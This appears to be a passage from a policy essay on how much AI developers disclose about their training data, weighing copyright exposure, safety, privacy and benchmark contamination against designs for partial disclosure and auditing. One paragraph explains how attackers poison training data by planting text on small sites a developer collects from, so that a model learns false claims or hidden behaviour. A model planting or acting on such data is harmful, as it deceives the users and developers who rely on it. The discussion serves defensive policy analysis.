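### Copyright suits

A developer that names its sources may give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, and several appeals have followed, according to Writer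 Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books, not for being open about them. But openness can hurt a company in other cases. Apple's paper about OpenELM, a model it had released openly, listed a public dataset called RedPajama among the training data. Until April 2024, RedPajama's web page said the dataset included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Two authors relied on this connection when they sued Apple, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) and 9to5Mac.

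Meta had an even more direct problem because its paper on the LLaMA model named Books3, a source that authors specifically objected to when they sued the company in 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI and Meta named in AI copyright complaints* describes a similar complaint against OpenAI, but that complaint cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise the authors' books. This is weaker evidence of training on the books, because a model could have learned their plots from reviews.

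Facts that come out in one lawsuit can also lead to another. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that tracks these cases, reports that the owners of at least 2,396 adult films sued Meta, apparently after seeing evidence from a case brought by authors.

The penalties for saying too little are often much smaller, which gives developers an incentive to be vague. Shen and colleagues note that California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013. That is less than Anthropic will pay for one book. Suppose a developer has trained on 100,000 pirated books, and naming the source would raise its chance of paying $3,000 for each by 5 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. Naming the source would add $15 million to its expected costs, as much as 6,000 violations at the maximum penalty.

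However, withholding data doesn't prevent lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024, since updated) included 80 copyright suits as of February 7, 2026. Courts can also force disclosure. Shen and colleagues cite an order that let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. In another case, Meta disclosed that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. But court cases are slow and concern only the works in dispute, so forecasters can't rely on them for timely information.

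Legal exposure is a strong reason not to publish a searchable corpus or a list of named books. It gives developers little reason to withhold how long they ran reinforcement learning or how many mathematics problems they commissioned. Synthetic text can be an exception, because OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A developer that had done this would have a legal reason to describe its synthetic data vaguely.

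### Safety and personal data

Sutskever expected safety to become a more important reason for secrecy as models became more capable. Training data can contain dangerous information, and a list of sources could help someone find it. A list of the documents a developer filtered out might be even worse. If someone published the titles of the documents on biological threats that O'Brien's team removed, for example, readers would know which documents to look for.

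On the other hand, outsiders sometimes find dangers that the people who assembled or used a dataset missed. Quartz reports that in 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand child abuse images in a public dataset that developers had already used to train popular image generators. Because the dataset was public, the researchers could examine it, but other people had also been able to share it widely and build it into several systems.

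Another risk is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, so that a model learns false claims or hidden behaviour. A published list of the developer's source websites would show attackers where to plant it. They can already guess that most developers use Wikipedia and GitHub, so the list would mainly help them find small sites that are easier to take over. Waiting until after training to publish the list protects the finished model, but not the next one if the developer collects from the same sites.

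Publishing an entire corpus could also expose personal information, including pages that people have since deleted. But people need some disclosure to protect their privacy. Shen and colleagues note that people can find out whether a developer used their information only by checking it against the training data, and that no current rule gives them the right to do so. A public checking service would need safeguards, because someone could enter a sentence about a neighbour's illness and learn whether it was in the data.

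In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare secrecy about AI with an old debate in computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding flaws.

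The comparison fits data poisoning well. A developer that assumes attackers don't know its sources may check the text less carefully, and people who could spot planted pages won't know which sites to watch. But openness helps only if people look at what is disclosed, and few outsiders will read much of a corpus of trillions of tokens. Hall and colleagues take this caveat about openness from the security expert Bruce Schneier's writing on open-source software.

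The comparison works badly for dangerous documents. A software company can repair a flaw after a researcher reports it, but nobody can undo the publication of a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Kerckhoffs also assumed that the users of a code would keep its key secret, and the dangerous text in a training corpus needs the same protection.

Safety is therefore a good reason to withhold hazardous documents, lists of filtered material and private text, and a fairly good reason not to name obscure websites. It is a poor reason to hide that a model was trained in a dangerous skill. When Moonshot announced that training on security tasks had improved Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking, it warned defenders without giving attackers the tasks.

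### Spoiling the benchmarks

A developer could also argue that publishing its data would contaminate benchmarks. Suppose it has written 10,000 practice problems that closely imitate a test. If it publishes them, other developers can train on them, and copies will spread across the web. Scores will rise, making the test less useful for comparing models. Publishing its private tests would be worse, because the developer's next model might learn the answers from the web.

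OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy about GPT-4 and didn't mention contamination. In its account of its trade secrets, xAI discusses competitors and doesn't mention contamination either.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the problems themselves. Secrecy about everything else makes contamination harder to detect, since it leaves outsiders with only indirect signs. Without revealing any questions, a developer could report how many from each public benchmark it found in its training data, how it searched for them, and how the model scored on the rest.

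If outside researchers use a developer's search tool to check whether a private test question was in the training data, they reveal the question to the developer. A neutral organisation could run the search instead. Researchers could also submit hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text, so that the developer never sees the wording. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so this method would miss paraphrases.

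A developer could truthfully report finding no phrases from a test in its training data and still mislead, because it could have trained on a disguised version of the test. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced a text whose phrases had been removed from the training data, apparently by piecing it together from fragments.

### Disclosures short of the full data

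Several designs would give outsiders useful information without publishing the corpus.

| Design | What a forecaster gains | What the developer risks | How a false statement could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by subject | Modestly better average forecasts | Competitors learn its priorities | An auditor checks the data |
| Frequency queries | Better forecasts of factual recall | Repeated queries reveal individual sources | Outsiders search for phrases they planted |
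| Confidential access | Whatever the inspectors publish | Leaks | Inspectors compare the description with the data and training records |
| Delayed release | A record of which data produced which scores | Copyright suits and misuse of dangerous text | Anyone can compare the data with earlier statements |
| Advance notice | Time to revise forecasts before release | Competitors learn its plans | An auditor checks the training records |

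**Shares by subject.** A developer could publish the percentages of code, mathematics, law and other subjects in its data. Liu and Bertsch's team modestly improved its predictions by using broad facts like these, along with some about architecture. The percentages should be given separately for each stage of training, because midtraining can use so few tokens that replacing all of its data would barely change the overall figures.

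xAI would probably object, since it says competitors would value knowing its data mixture. Reporting ranges, such as 10–15% code, would reveal less of the recipe and cost forecasters little. Outsiders could roughly check the figures by sampling from an empty prompt, but most commercial models don't accept one, so an auditor would usually have to check the data instead.

Developers could offer a service that reports how many training documents contain a given term or pair of names. If it rounded each count to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, the true count would differ from the answer by a factor of at most about 3.2. If accuracy rose with document count as it does for BLOOM on trivia questions, the rounding would shift a forecast by no more than 5 percentage points. The service would help most with subjects covered mainly by licensed or synthetic text, for which public corpora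 are a poor guide.

The main danger for the developer is that a publisher could enter a distinctive sentence from a novel, learn that the novel was in the data, and sue. The service could prevent this by answering "fewer than 1,000" for anything rarer. But that would also hide much of what a forecaster might want to know, including most leaked test questions and the difference between 10 documents and nearly 1,000, which corresponds to about 20 points on the same slope.

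To test the service's honesty, outsiders could put an invented phrase on web pages that the developer is likely to collect. If the model later completed the phrase but the service reported no matches, the count would almost certainly be false. With the limit in place, the testers would need to put the phrase on at least 1,000 pages.

Developers could give outsiders confidential access to their training data instead of publishing it. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A government institute or independent auditor could go further and inspect the data itself. This would help forecasters only if the inspectors published something, such as a forecast of the model's score on new programming tests or a statement that it had been trained heavily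 on similar tests.

This design handles dangerous text and trade secrets best, provided the inspectors keep them secret. It might also remain lawful if xAI wins its case. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a law that makes companies speak to the public, and distinguished this from a duty to report to the government. Courts generally apply a very strict free-speech test to laws that compel public speech, so a law requiring confidential reports might be easier to defend.

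Inspectors can still miss withheld data, because it is much easier to confirm that a developer used the data it handed over than to confirm that it handed over everything. Shen and colleagues describe two possible remedies. A developer could publish a hash of its whole dataset before training, which would reveal any later substitution but wouldn't, on its own, reveal an extra dataset that the developer had left out. It could also train inside secure hardware that certifies which program ran and on which data. Researchers still need to make the stronger methods practical for large models, and government agencies employ few people with the expertise to carry out inspections.

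A developer could publish its training data a year after releasing a model, when the data would be worth less to competitors. Forecasters could then study which data had produced which scores. Security researchers often delay publication in a similar way, reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after the company has had time to fix it.

Delaying disclosure helps in security because someone uses the time to fix the flaw. A year's delay doesn't make a pirated book legal or a dangerous document safe, so the developer would still have to leave such material out of the disclosure or describe it only in general terms. The information would also come too late to help forecast the capabilities of the model it describes.

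A company could announce, for example, that it will greatly expand graded practice in accounting and chip design over the next six months. Forecasters could then account for this practice before the scores appeared, instead of guessing whether it had happened. The notice would not name any books or websites, so copyright owners and data poisoners would learn little from it.

The notice would need to cover every subject in which practice was increasing substantially. If it left out mathematics, a forecaster could then conclude that no large increase was coming in that subject, and wouldn't raise a prediction to allow for practice that never happened. The forecaster could learn almost nothing from the omission if the company could choose what to announce.

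It would be hard to prove from a model's scores that a company's notice was false. A company might train a model heavily on accounting and fail to improve it, or the model might improve at a skill the company never mentioned, as general coding practice probably improved Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking. Some companies might also exaggerate their plans to attract investors. An auditor could settle most such cases by checking the notice against the list of training environments and the computing power spent on each.

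Advance notice to the public, overlap figures at release and confidential access for an auditor would together give forecasters most of what they need. The remaining objection is competition. If only one company gave notice, it would show competitors its plans without seeing theirs, so even a company that favoured the idea would have good reason to wait for a rule that applied to every developer.
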